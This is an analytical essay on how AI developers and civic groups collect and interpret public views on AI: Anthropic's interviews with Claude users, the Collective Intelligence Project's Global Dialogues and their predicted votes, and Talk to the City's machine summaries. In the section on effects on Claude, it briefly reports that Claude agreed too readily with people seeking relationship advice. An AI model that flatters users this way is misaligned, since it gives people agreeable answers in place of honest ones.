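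The order of the questions probably also affected which concerns came up. Asking about threats to a personal vision encourages personal answers, so concerns about the environment (4%) or democracy (3%) may have seemed off topic. Anthropic could have measured this effect by asking a random few thousand of the 80,508 participants about their concerns first.

### What productivity is for

Many participants first said they wanted AI to help with their work. According to Anthropic, other priorities emerged when the interviewer asked what this help would make possible. For example, a wish to automate emails turned out to be about having more time with family. Anthropic concludes that most of the participants' visions for AI reflect a desire "that AI helps them live better, not simply work faster".

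On one reading, this is what an interview is for, since a questionnaire would have recorded only "automate my email". The Colombian participant described cooking with their mother on a particular day, which is hard to dismiss as a polite phrase. The follow-up also didn't push everyone toward family life. Professional excellence was still the most common main hope, and none of the three participants who published their transcripts mentioned family when answering the follow-up. One wanted to be "the conductor of the symphony" in software projects, another wanted more time for making games, and the third wanted to stop forgetting things.

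The other reading is that the question steered people. "What's the larger hope behind that?" assumes that there is one. A person who likes their job and only wants to do it faster has to come up with something grander, and few people would be embarrassed to say they want time with family. It is also hard to think of a useful tool that wouldn't prompt similar answers. If people were asked what they want from a dishwasher, and then what that would make possible, many would mention time with their children. That would be true, but a manufacturer would learn less about dishwashers from it than from their first answer.

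*Interview with Claude* contains a plainer case of steering. When asked about the larger hope, the participant, a visual effects artist with ADHD, listed chores: reminders, an up-to-date calendar, groceries. The interviewer replied that "the deeper goal is to free up mental bandwidth" and asked whether that sounded right, and the participant wrote "Yeah." The interviewer's phrase "mental bandwidth" appears again in Anthropic's summary of what about a third of people want. However, the participant then wrote with some feeling about how hard life with ADHD is, so the leading question didn't end discussion of the subject. Since this person had asked for a planning assistant from the start, the label might well have been the same without the leading question.

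Both readings seem partly right. The follow-up gets real answers to "what is efficiency good for?", but Anthropic presents them as answers to "what do you want from AI?" It would help to know how Claude would have coded the answers before and after the follow-up, and how many people moved. Anthropic says only "many". Asking a random half of participants a neutral question, such as "Can you tell me more about that?", would show how many of them bring up family and free time on their own.

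### Who was missing

The second study left out people who don't use AI, people who use only other companies' products, people who had tried Claude and given up, and people who use it only through an employer's account. It also could not include anyone who closed the pop-up. Indifference and resentment are probably most common in these groups.

The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans online in November and December 2025 for the first round of Anthropic's Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov weighted the sample to match the US population aged 16 and over, including people who never use AI. In the survey, 64% were worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency and 52% about misinformation. In the interviews, by comparison, about 25% of North American participants raised jobs or the economy.

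Most of that difference probably comes from how the questions were asked rather than who took part. The survey showed people a list of 20 harms and counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried, while interview participants had to think of a concern themselves. The hopes differ for a similar reason. Nearly half of the Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes, but they were choosing from a list of hopes for AI in general, while the interviewer asked participants what AI could do for their own lives.

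Comparisons within the survey are more informative about the missing people, because users and non-users answered the same questions. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Cognitive dependency worried 46% of daily users at work and 62% of people who never used AI there. The 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on the list and more trusting of every institution, including AI companies. A study confined to Claude users therefore very likely understates how worried the public is. It may be less misleading about regulation, since 74% of those heavy users wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all Americans.

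The two studies agree on some points. Job loss and the decline of people's own thinking rank high among the concerns in both, and teachers stand out in both. Teachers were two and a half to three times as likely as the average interview participant to have seen cognitive atrophy firsthand, and in the survey only people in arts and design were more worried about dependency. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement supports a finding better than another 80,000 interviews with Claude users would.

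### What outsiders can check

Other researchers can reanalyze all 1,250 transcripts from the first study. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to code them for ways in which AI hides something about a worker from colleagues. It found 822 cases in which people let AI disguise their effort, attention or uncertainty, and only 50 in which they tried to avoid this. When AI threatened to replace their own voice or their ability to stand behind their work, the counts were much closer, with 464 cases of letting it happen and 344 of trying to avoid it. Anthropic had reported that professionals keep the tasks central to their identity and delegate routine work. The reanalysis found a similar division between identity and labor, but its account is less flattering. Two human coders also labeled 50 transcripts without seeing the model's labels, and they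 agreed with it on about 84% of judgments about whether, and how clearly, each kind of concealment appeared.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) showed that some of the scientists could be identified from what they said in the released transcripts. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had removed details only as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

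For the second study, Anthropic published its percentages, an appendix on methods, and selected quotations with identifying details removed. This approach protects people who talked about illness, grief and war, but readers can't recode the interviews from quotations. The outside groups in the 2026 pilot worked with summaries of ordinary Claude use, not with the interviews. Under its terms for interviews since March 2026, Anthropic may share responses with researchers or journalists it chooses, subject to the choices participants make during the session.

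Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which gives guidance for that pilot, warns that if Claude has to make a judgment about every conversation, it will make one even when the conversation offers no basis for it. This problem could also affect the interview classifiers. When Claude classified hopes and concerns, it was able to assign none, and it left 1% of people without a hope and 11% without a concern. The seven-point rating of each person's overall attitude to AI, on which the country comparisons of sentiment depend, looks more vulnerable.

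### Effects on Claude

Anthropic says that the interviews help shape how it builds Claude, but its reports on them don't mention any specific change to the model. In March 2026 it wrote that the interviews had reinforced the importance of existing work and raised new questions. The clearest result was another study on whether Claude improves people's lives over time. *Wellbeing and AI use* has since examined that question.

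Anthropic has been more specific about research on ordinary chats. After finding that Claude agreed too readily with people who wanted relationship advice, it created training data for those situations, and Opus 4.7 did this half as often as Opus 4.6. The chats showed what Claude was doing wrong and in which situations, so the researchers knew what to fix. The interviews are harder to act on. In the second study, 10.8% of participants worried that AI is too agreeable or permissive and 11.7% that it is too restricted, but developers can't tell from these figures what Claude should do when someone asks it for advice.

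## How the Global Dialogues work and what they have found

Participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues vote on one another's answers, unlike Anthropic's interviewees, who talked only to Claude. The organization has run eight rounds with about 1,000 people in each.

### From recruitment to results

Prolific, which supplies the participants, divides the world into regions and gives each region a share of the places equal to its share of the world's population. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study that Prolific published about its own client, gives the example of Southeast Asia, which gets 8.5% of the places if it has 8.5% of the world's people. Where Prolific has many members, it also balances the sample by sex and country. Where it has few, places go to people from any country in the region, first come,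 first served. If a region fills slowly, Prolific's staff repost the study and message people directly.

The questions are available in seven languages. Software translates them, and people then adapt the translations. On Remesh, participants write in one of these languages and read everyone else's answers in translation. A session in 2025 took about 30 minutes. Some questions are polls with fixed options. The rest are open questions, and participants vote on the answers. The Collective Intelligence Project repeats a core set of poll questions in every round to track changes, and outside organizations can also submit questions.

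A poll percentage is the share of people who chose an option. The percentages attached to open answers are a different kind of figure, although the two often appear side by side. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a post about the eighth round, 52% of participants chose a society with guaranteed jobs over one with a guaranteed income. A few lines later, the answer "Because working is part of my purpose in life" has 60% agreement, although most of the 1,041 participants almost certainly never saw that answer.

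### Filling in the missing votes

Suppose 1,000 people each write one answer to an open question and vote on ten answers by others. Their 10,000 votes cover 1% of the million possible pairs of a person and an answer. Votes in real dialogues are similarly sparse. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) analyzes three Remesh dialogues with about 300 people each, in which agree and disagree votes covered just under 2% of the pairs.

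In the example, each answer gets about ten votes. If seven of the ten are in favor, the 95% confidence interval for the true level of agreement runs from about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to rank one answer above another. Remesh therefore predicts the other 990,000 votes.

Andrew Konya of Remesh and several colleagues published a model for this in 2022. As Lequeu and colleagues describe it, a language model first turns the text of each answer into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then converts this into a shorter list. Each participant also has a short list, which starts out random. To predict whether a participant agrees with an answer, the program multiplies the two short lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

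P(person *i* agrees with answer *j*) = σ(**u**ᵢ · **W**ᵀ**e**ⱼ)

Here **e**ⱼ is the long list for the answer, **W** is a table of numbers that shortens it, **u**ᵢ is the participant's list, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a participant's list is (1.5, −0.5) and the answer's short list is (1, 1), multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 1, which σ turns into a 73% predicted chance of agreement. During training, the program adjusts **W** and the participants' lists until the predictions fit the 10,000 known votes as well as possible.

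As in film recommendations, if people who liked two answers about privacy tended to dislike a third, the model will predict that a new person who liked the first two dislikes the third as well. Using the text helps with answers that have few votes, because the model can draw on votes for answers with similar meanings. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* cites evidence that the number of votes needed may grow only in proportion to the number of people, even though the number of person-answer pairs grows with its square. If so, ten votes per person could still be enough in a dialogue with 10,000 people, although they would cover only 0.1% of the pairs.

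The program keeps the real votes and adds the predicted ones. An answer's level of agreement is the share of favorable votes in the completed table. In the example, 99% of the votes used to calculate each percentage are predictions.

This is a bigger problem for small groups. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 participants are nurses. Together they cast 300 votes, but the average answer gets only 0.3 votes from nurses, and about three-quarters of the answers get none. The model has to estimate the nurses' views from their other votes and from people who voted similarly. This can work well if nurses follow the general pattern. But if they differ from everyone else only on AI in hospitals, the model has very little data on that difference, and the completed table will probably show them agreeing with everyone else about hospitals too.

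Lequeu and colleagues tested this kind of error on consultations from three platforms. They hid 15% of the votes, had several models predict them, and compared the predictions with the real votes, individually and in total. They point out that a model can get 75% of the hidden votes right and still lower an answer's approval from 80% to 40%. In their tests, a model's accuracy on individual votes was a poor predictor of how well it preserved overall levels of support. Even with the best model, the approval rate of the worst-affected group was off by an average of about 22 percentage points. The Konya model offered the best compromise between accuracy and distortion, which is mildly reassuring for users of Remesh.

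The 22-point figure doesn't carry over directly to the Global Dialogues. Lequeu and colleagues left out the votes in which Remesh participants choose between two answers, and a part of the Konya model that uses the discussion's context. The Remesh answers in their data also had only about six agree or disagree votes each, so some of the measured error may be noise in the hidden votes. Still, it is hard to see how any model could reliably detect the unusual opinion of a few dozen people on an answer when few of them have voted on it.

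### Finding answers that many groups accept

*'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (2023) presents two ways to choose a winner from the completed table. One is to pick the most popular answer, and the other, known as bridging, is to pick an answer that people on different sides accept. Suppose 80% of participants live in cities and 20% in the countryside. Answer A appeals to 90% of the city people and 40% of the country people, and answer B to 70% and 66%. A wins overall, by 80% to 69%. But ranking answers by their support in the group that likes them least makes B the winner, by 66% to 40%.

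*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* used bridging as one step in developing guidelines with the US public for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. GPT-4 turned points of consensus into policy clauses, experts and members of the public helped revise them, and a final vote followed. Overall support for the guidelines was 75% to 81%, and at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers compared, including political parties. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 participants and cost about $10,000. The final vote on the finished text is a good safeguard because people can reject clauses that were included because of bad predictions.

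Without such a vote, bridging depends heavily on the numbers for small groups, which are the least reliable in the table. It also favors answers that are hard to object to. Among the eighth-round answers that the Collective Intelligence Project quotes, the one with the highest overall agreement, 72%, came from someone who couldn't decide between guaranteed jobs and guaranteed income. The answer ends with a sentence that few people would vote against but that doesn't help anyone choose: "Balancing financial security with the human need for meaningful contribution is a complex challenge."

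Reported disagreements between groups should be read with even more care. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, 10% of Buddhist participants and 75% of those in Indonesia agreed that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence". Indonesia has about 3.5% of the world's population, so a proportional sample of 1,041 would include around 36 Indonesians. If each participant voted on ten of 1,000 answers, as in the earlier example, the chance that any of the Indonesians voted on this one is about a third. Unless Remesh showed this answer to far more people than average, the 75% figure is almost entirely a prediction.

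The same post quotes four more answers about idleness and moral decline, with agreement between 10% and 19% among Buddhists and between 74% and 79% among people aged 56 to 65 or people in Western Asia. These four gaps may be one guess repeated rather than separate confirmation, because a model that uses the meaning of the text will make similar predictions for similar answers. The largest gaps are also likely to include a good deal of error, because there are many groups and answers to compare.

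### Reactions without follow-up questions

Participants vote on one another's answers, but nobody asks them to explain their votes. A person who agrees that "meaningful work gives people purpose, stability, and social connection" may care about only one of the three.

In the eighth round, 57% of participants said they would want free public services for their community if AI automated many jobs, and only 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver resources, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people, and 9% wanted government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to deliver them. That is plausible, since 56% of participants distrusted their government. But they may also have thought that a global fund would be too remote to run a local clinic. One follow-up question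 from an interviewer, such as "You chose public services earlier, so why cash here?", would have helped separate these explanations.

### What participants have reported

The best-known finding is about trust, but sources disagree on what its 58% figure measures. *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's summary of the first seven rounds, reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Banks reports that 58% trust their chatbots and 30% trust their representatives. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, reports that 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project elsewhere puts agreement with almost the same statement at 37%, and the eighth round found 38%.

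These are three different claims. Banks's version, which gives separate shares for chatbots and representatives, seems the most likely source of the 58%, but it doesn't establish that 58% trust chatbots more than representatives. If 58% trust chatbots and 30% trust representatives, the share who trust chatbots but not representatives could be anywhere from 28% to 58%. The two kinds of trust also differ, because someone can trust a chatbot to give them a recipe without wanting it to set their taxes.

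More people also trust chatbots (55%) than trust the companies that make them (about 34%). At OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* (2025), a recorded event about the dialogues, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang called this gap very consistent across the world, but put it closer to 30 points.

The findings on emotion depend just as much on wording. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 36.3% of participants said they had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". *How the World Lives with AI* appears to base a much stronger claim on this figure, that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. Someone could say yes to the survey question because a chatbot gave good advice after an argument, without thinking it was conscious. In a post that discusses consciousness, Zarinah Agnew, the organization's research director,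 quotes answers of this type, such as "She understood exactly what I meant and gave me great suggestions", with which 34 participants agreed. The figures on behavior are easier to interpret. Two-thirds of participants use AI for emotional support at least once a month, and 11% would consider a romantic relationship with an AI.

In the eighth round, participants compared a "Guaranteed Jobs Society" with a "Guaranteed Income Society", and 52% preferred the jobs society and 39% the income society. The jobs option included shorter hours and better conditions, while in the income option work was "no longer central", so the comparison isn't between today's jobs and a basic income. Only 26.6% of participants said their current job met their own definition of a good one, so many may have been choosing the shorter hours and better conditions. The open question that followed began with fairly neutral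 wording, "Please explain why you expressed a preference", and the replies in favor of jobs were mostly about identity, purpose and social connection.

In the same round, participants chose from a fixed list of reasons why the benefits of AI should be shared. The most common choice, at 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% saw it as payment for the use of people's data. Among Europeans, lost jobs narrowly ranked first. Participants might have given other reasons without a list to choose from.

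### Whom the sample represents

The Collective Intelligence Project launched the dialogues publicly at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 and scheduled them every two months that year. It counts six rounds in 2025 but seven in its 2025 index, so the first was probably a pilot before the launch. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* covers the sixth round, which was about AI agents that book travel, transfer money or negotiate for people. The project worked with Windfall Trust on the eighth round, which was about sharing AI's wealth.

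| Round | Participants | Countries | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 | about 60 | 199 |
| 2 | 1,105 | about 55 | 136 |
| 3 | 971 | 63 | 166 |
| 4 | 1,050 | 57 | 233 |
| 5 | 1,057 | about 60 | 195 |
| 6 | 1,037 | about 60 | 202 |
| 7 | 1,022 | 65 | 188 |
| 8 | 1,041 | 64 | n/a |

The figures for the first seven rounds come from *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026). Hadfield works for the Collective Intelligence Project, but he assesses its sample less favorably than the project's own publicity, which has described the participants as "a representative sample of the globe".

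Hadfield divides the world into groups such as Nigerian women in a certain age bracket. For each group, he takes the difference between its share of the sample and its share of the world's population. He adds up the sizes of these differences and subtracts half the total from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. The dialogues score 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country, but only 0.34 for country, gender and age combined. To match the world on all three at once, about two-thirds of the sample would have to come from other groups. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach a combined score of only 0.79, because there are more groups than people in the sample.

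Researchers can correct for such imbalances by weighting underrepresented groups more heavily, but the results then depend heavily on a few people. The "effective sample" in the table is the size of a simple random sample that would be as precise as the weighted one. It averages 189, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 for a random sample of 1,075. When Hadfield weights for city and countryside instead, the average drops to 96 and the margin rises to 10 points, because so few rural people take part. Unweighted results are more precise, but they describe the panel rather than the world's population.

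This makes trends hard to interpret. In the 2025 index, 55% of people expected AI to make good jobs less available, compared with 60% in the eighth round. That could be a real change, but 5 points is within the margin of error for a weighted result.

Weighting also can't correct for differences between rural Prolific members and their neighbors who have no internet access. In the eighth round, 67% of participants were under 35 and 98% encountered AI at least weekly, so the dialogues, like Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, mostly miss people who have little to do with AI. The UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, mainly by telephone. A whole Global Dialogue has about that many participants, an average of around 16 per country. However, Hadfield finds that the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey with far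 larger samples, matches the world's population less closely than the dialogues do, because it covers fewer countries.

The Collective Intelligence Project says it did not aim for statistically precise results for individual countries, but people still compare countries. At the OpenAI event, Nabiha Syed, executive director of the Mozilla Foundation, was fascinated by a "tremendous" difference in economic anxiety between Canada and the United States. Canada has about 0.5% of the world's population, so a proportional sample would include about five Canadians per round.

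Seven languages are also few for more than 60 countries, so many participants must be reading and writing in a second language. Participants may sometimes vote against an answer because it was translated clumsily. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho warn that a question people easily understand in one country can confuse people in another where fewer know or use AI.

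It is unclear how many people have taken part more than once, though they could easily do so in regions where Prolific has few members and fills places on a first-come basis. The first seven rounds add up to 7,522 participations, while the Collective Intelligence Project has cited both "more than 6,000 people" and, for 2025 alone, "over 10,000 participants". Repeat participation might explain the lower figure, but it can't explain the higher one. In 2026, the organization planned to introduce panels that follow the same people over time, which would make changes in opinion much easier to detect. Paid participants may also have a chatbot write their answers, a problem covered later that panels wouldn't solve.

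### What people have done with the data

The Collective Intelligence Project publishes its data for anyone to use. Its 2025 competition attracted more than 500 participants from 30 countries (*Global Dialogues Challenge*). Saranyan Vigraham won overall with a detective game that teaches children how views of AI differ between cultures. Kashish Kalra won the storytelling prize for an exploration of how people want to interact with AI, and Megha Goel won the creativity prize for a tool that lets people write limericks with an AI around untranslatable words. Ganesh Gopalkrishna Hegde won the applicability prize for an interactive atlas of attitudes to AI in more than 40 countries, although comparisons between countries are the kind the sample supports least well.

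The Collective Intelligence Project has also used the data to build a "digital twin" evaluation, which measures how faithfully an AI model reproduces the views of different demographic groups. The poll answers suit this purpose well, but votes on open answers would suit it poorly if they included predicted votes, because the test would then partly measure whether one model agrees with another. The evaluation runs on Weval, the organization's platform for turning public priorities into tests of AI models. In a separate Weval project on political bias, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the responses.

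The Collective Intelligence Project writes that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the UK and US AI safety institutes used insights from the dialogues to test their assumptions and shape their evaluation plans. It adds that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa drew on the findings for advisory reports and procurement planning, and that Weval's evaluations influenced how developers tuned and released models. These claims may be true, but the review doesn't name a model or policy that changed, or describe it before and after the change. Anthropic's work on relationship advice, which relied on ordinary chats, came much closer to providing that kind of evidence.

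## Talk to the City and the machine reading of open answers

When participants in a Global Dialogue vote on one another's answers, the votes give at least a rough idea of which answers have support. Most open answers come without votes, so researchers have to read them all, and when there are thousands, they increasingly use a language model to do it. Talk to the City, the AI Objectives Institute's open-source program, does only this reading.

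### From a spreadsheet to a report

The program starts from a spreadsheet in which each row holds one comment and the name or number of the person who made it. The comments can be survey answers, social media posts or transcribed interviews. Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, describe four further steps, for which they used OpenAI's GPT-4:

1. The model reads all the text and proposes a list of topics and subtopics.
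2. It goes through the responses one by one, writes down the main claims in each and files every claim under a subtopic, along with the passage it came from.
3. It compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those that mean the same thing, keeping the source passages of both.
4. The program sorts the topics by their number of claims and builds a web page on which readers can open a claim and see the quotations behind it.

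According to the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), processing about 100 paragraph-long responses usually costs under $10. The person creating the report can edit the model's instructions at every step. They can suggest the main themes, limit the number of topics, set the length of the quotations and make the model merge claims more or less readily.

Earlier versions extracted the arguments before creating any topics. The software turned each argument into a list of numbers, as Remesh does with answers, and grouped arguments with similar lists, according to *Talk to the City*, a page of notes by Hirokazu Nishio, who has used the program in Japan. Readers saw a map with a dot for every argument, even an eccentric one. They could also type questions to a cluster of opinions and get a reply, as *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* describes. Writing the topics first probably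 makes them easier to read, but a comment that fits none of them may contribute nothing to the report.

*Finding cruxes in T3C* explains that the reports sort claims and topics by frequency, which favors common ideas. The post describes a later addition that has the model write statements on which the speakers would disagree and ranks them by how controversial they are. That should help when opinion is evenly split, but a statement that only one speaker among hundreds disputes would presumably still rank near the bottom.

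### Five comments about a chatbot

Suppose a city asks residents what they think of a chatbot for its help desk and gets five comments. The model proposes three subtopics: speed, accuracy and general support. The comments and claims below are invented, but a model could plausibly take each step.

| Comment | Extracted claim | Claim after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: "I renewed my parking permit at midnight." | The chatbot is available at any hour | The chatbot saves time (3 people) |
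| Ben: "I'm for it, if I can still reach a person." | The city should use the chatbot | The city should use the chatbot (1 person) |
| Carla: "Anything to avoid the phone queue." | The chatbot shortens waiting times | The chatbot saves time (3 people) |
| Dev: "It's quick, but it got my mother's benefits wrong." | The chatbot is quick; it makes mistakes about benefits | The chatbot saves time (3 people); it makes mistakes about benefits (1 person) |
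| Ella: "I won't explain my money problems to a machine." | None | None |

A summary of this report might read, "Residents support the chatbot because it saves time, though there is some concern about accuracy." The model dropped Ben's condition when it extracted his claim. A reader who opens the claim can still find it if the report quotes him in full, but not if the quotation stops after "I'm for it". Ella's objection disappeared because no subtopic covered privacy or embarrassment. She is the only person who wouldn't use the service at all, which the city would presumably want to know. Dev's complaint is still there, but it counts as one person against three, even though losing benefits matters more than waiting on the phone.

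Different instructions could prevent each of these losses. If the model were told to keep every "if" and "but", for example, the report would be longer, because it would have to list "yes, if I can reach a person" separately from a plain "yes".

### Michigan

The most careful check of Talk to the City comes from a project with Silent Cry, a nonprofit that supports formerly incarcerated people and their families. In summer 2023, 12 people in Michigan, 10 of them formerly incarcerated, gave video interviews about the problems their community faced and how to solve them. The model extracted 529 claims from about eight hours of video. The participants then reviewed the claims, because this was an early trial with a marginalized group.

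They flagged 26 of the 529, or 4.9%. Only seven of these were inaccurate summaries, and four were under the wrong topic. The other 15 were duplicates or claims that participants wanted removed for other reasons. Turan and McKenzie found no invented claims. This is encouraging, because interviewees are very well placed to judge whether a claim reflects what they said. The error rate may be slightly understated, though, since half the participants flagged nothing and some of them may have skimmed. The *Process Card*, drawing on all the reports up to then, gives a less favorable figure, with up to 10% of the extracted opinions redundant or in the wrong place.

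The 4.9% doesn't measure omissions, because participants reviewed only what the model had extracted. The review measured precision (the share of extracted claims that are right) but not recall (the share of what people said that the model extracted). Turan and McKenzie give an example of poor recall. One woman couldn't find housing after prison, although she had done everything right, and moved into an abandoned house because she felt safest there. She repaired it over the years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. No version of the report quoted this story in support of better access to housing. They conclude that models are better at finding broad themes than interesting details, which is a serious weakness in a project meant to make people's experiences vivid to lawmakers.

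The model also used words such as "convict", which the community avoids. Turan and McKenzie also worry that training a model to be less offensive could lead it to soften opinions that participants expressed harshly. A faithful report may need to leave out rude words that the model introduces while keeping those that participants used.

The finished report linked claims to video clips, and one participant found it moving to see his own interview there. Turan and McKenzie don't name any law or policy that changed as a result.

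### Taiwan and a blockchain project

Later in 2023, the Taiwan AI Academy held five workshops on topics such as medical data, education and the governance of language models. More than 400 people took part, and the organizers collected over 2,000 opinions. Talk to the City's report included themes that ran through several workshops, such as AI's effects on society and culture. Turan and McKenzie suspect that a human analyst would have kept to the five official topics, but they didn't have one analyze the opinions for comparison.

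With this much text, the model also merged ideas that were only partly related. One claim in a version of the report was that technology might reduce caregivers' hospital visits. One of the comments behind it was about whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital trips for patients, and another was about whether fewer people would need to accompany them. Turan and McKenzie advise users to look for mix-ups like this rather than for made-up claims. They kept a long list of topics to limit the problem, but this made the report harder to skim.

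The organizers report that GPT-4 summarized the transcripts before they used Talk to the City. If the program worked from those summaries, its "quotations" could come from GPT-4's paraphrase rather than a participant's words.

The developers and Taiwan's digital ministry interviewed several people who had used other online deliberation tools. They thought the report conveyed context better than earlier tools such as Polis, where people vote on one another's short statements. This is evidence that the report was readable, but nobody in Taiwan checked its accuracy the way the Michigan participants had.

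A trial with the Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project, produced a sparse report because members wrote very little. Fewer than half responded, and many of those who did voted without giving reasons. Turan and McKenzie suggest using a chatbot to draw out members' reasons, so that AI would interview them as well as read their answers.

They also argue that a model suits such groups because it has no stake in the outcome, whereas a member who summarized the debate would gain influence over it. But someone still has to write the model's instructions. A member who suggests the main themes and decides how readily the model merges claims has much of the same influence, which is harder for others to notice.

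### Japan

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without party backing and received 154,638 votes, or 2.3% (Nishio, 2024, *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election*). His campaign used Talk to the City to map public opinion, but it is hard to attribute any votes or policies to the program. The best-documented changes to his platform came from GitHub, a site where programmers propose edits to one another's files. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that he accepted 87 suggestions there, including one for public funding of a vaccine for pregnant women. Nishio, who was on the team, later complained in *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization* that people who had looked at the map had nowhere to discuss it.

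The Tokyo Metropolitan Government then gathered 27,915 opinions on what the city should be like in the 2050s. It analyzed them with Talk to the City and other methods, according to Nishio's *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*. *ブロードリスニングによって集まった意見について*, the government's summary of the opinions and what it did with them, documents their effect on the policy areas in its long-term plan. The city added an area for young people, separated child-rearing from children, and split "safety and security" into four areas, one of them medical care. Changing the plan's headings is a modest result, but it is the kind of decision that a program for sorting comments into topics can most credibly inform.

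In March 2025, Anno's team released Kouchou AI, which is partly based on Talk to the City. Nishio explains in *public information AI* that the tool lets readers move from broad groups of opinions to narrower ones and picks out dense clusters, in which many opinions are close together. This makes a crowded map easier to read, but it also directs attention away from people like Ella, whose opinion has no close neighbors.

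Anno won a seat in Japan's upper house in July 2025, and his new party, Team Mirai, has since built an AI interviewer. By early December it had conducted more than 8,200 interviews. For one consultation, on shrinking the national legislature, a model condensed more than 36,000 messages into 13 findings. Another of the party's chatbots turns conversations into proposed edits to its manifesto. Schneier and Sanders report that the party received about 9,700 suggestions for one version, 98% of them from the chatbot, and accepted 348, including 190 from the chatbot. It therefore accepted about 2% of the chatbot's suggestions and roughly 80% of the others. The chatbot probably attracted many more casual and repetitive ideas, but it may also have weakened some good ones when it rewrote them.

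Anno told Schneier and Sanders that the tools might attract an unusual group of people or distort what they say. He therefore uses them to discover a range of views and doesn't treat the results as vote counts. The evidence from Michigan and Taiwan supports limiting the tools to that use.

### How accurately models code and summarize

To test a model's coding, researchers usually compare it with human coders. In the reanalysis of Anthropic's interviews with professionals, two people agreed with GPT-5.4 on about 84% of judgments. How good that is depends on how common the labels were. Suppose a label fits one passage in ten, and a person and a model each assign it at random to a tenth of the passages. They will agree 82% of the time, because both usually leave it off. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by the largest possible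 improvement on chance. With 84% agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa would be only about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. A high percentage is therefore least reassuring for rare labels, which often matter most in a study of values.

Sorting comments by topic is easier than judging what they imply. In 2023, Small and colleagues had Claude sort comments from Polis and label them at two levels of detail. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that Claude handled this well and that the researchers saw little harm in occasional errors. That seems right for a live discussion, where people can still read a comment filed under the wrong heading, but in a report that counts claims by topic, the same error changes the results.

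*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 300 written opinions from people in the United States on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which then scored summaries by 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1.

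The ground truth is therefore a prediction of whether a person would feel represented. DeliberationJudge's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's actual ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model tested. This is a clear improvement, but the agreement is still only moderate. For representativeness, DeliberationJudge's ranking of the five original models had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's ranking. With only five models, a random order would do at least that well about one time in six.

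The 18 models' overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then leveled off. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the order of the opinions affects the summary. The study's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but its results section reports no meaningful effect of order.

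To examine minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. They asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and the summaries were less representative of those who said yes. The gap was up to 0.08 points on tariffs, which is about as large as the overall difference between the best and worst models, and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, and for these the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they picked groups of the same size at random, the gap nearly vanished, so group size alone doesn't explain the result.

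The two methods mostly identified different people, with less than 10% overlap. For example, one person who wrote that more data was needed on tariffs felt like an outsider but held a common view, while another who used AI to help ferment kombucha gave an unusual answer but didn't feel like an outsider at all.

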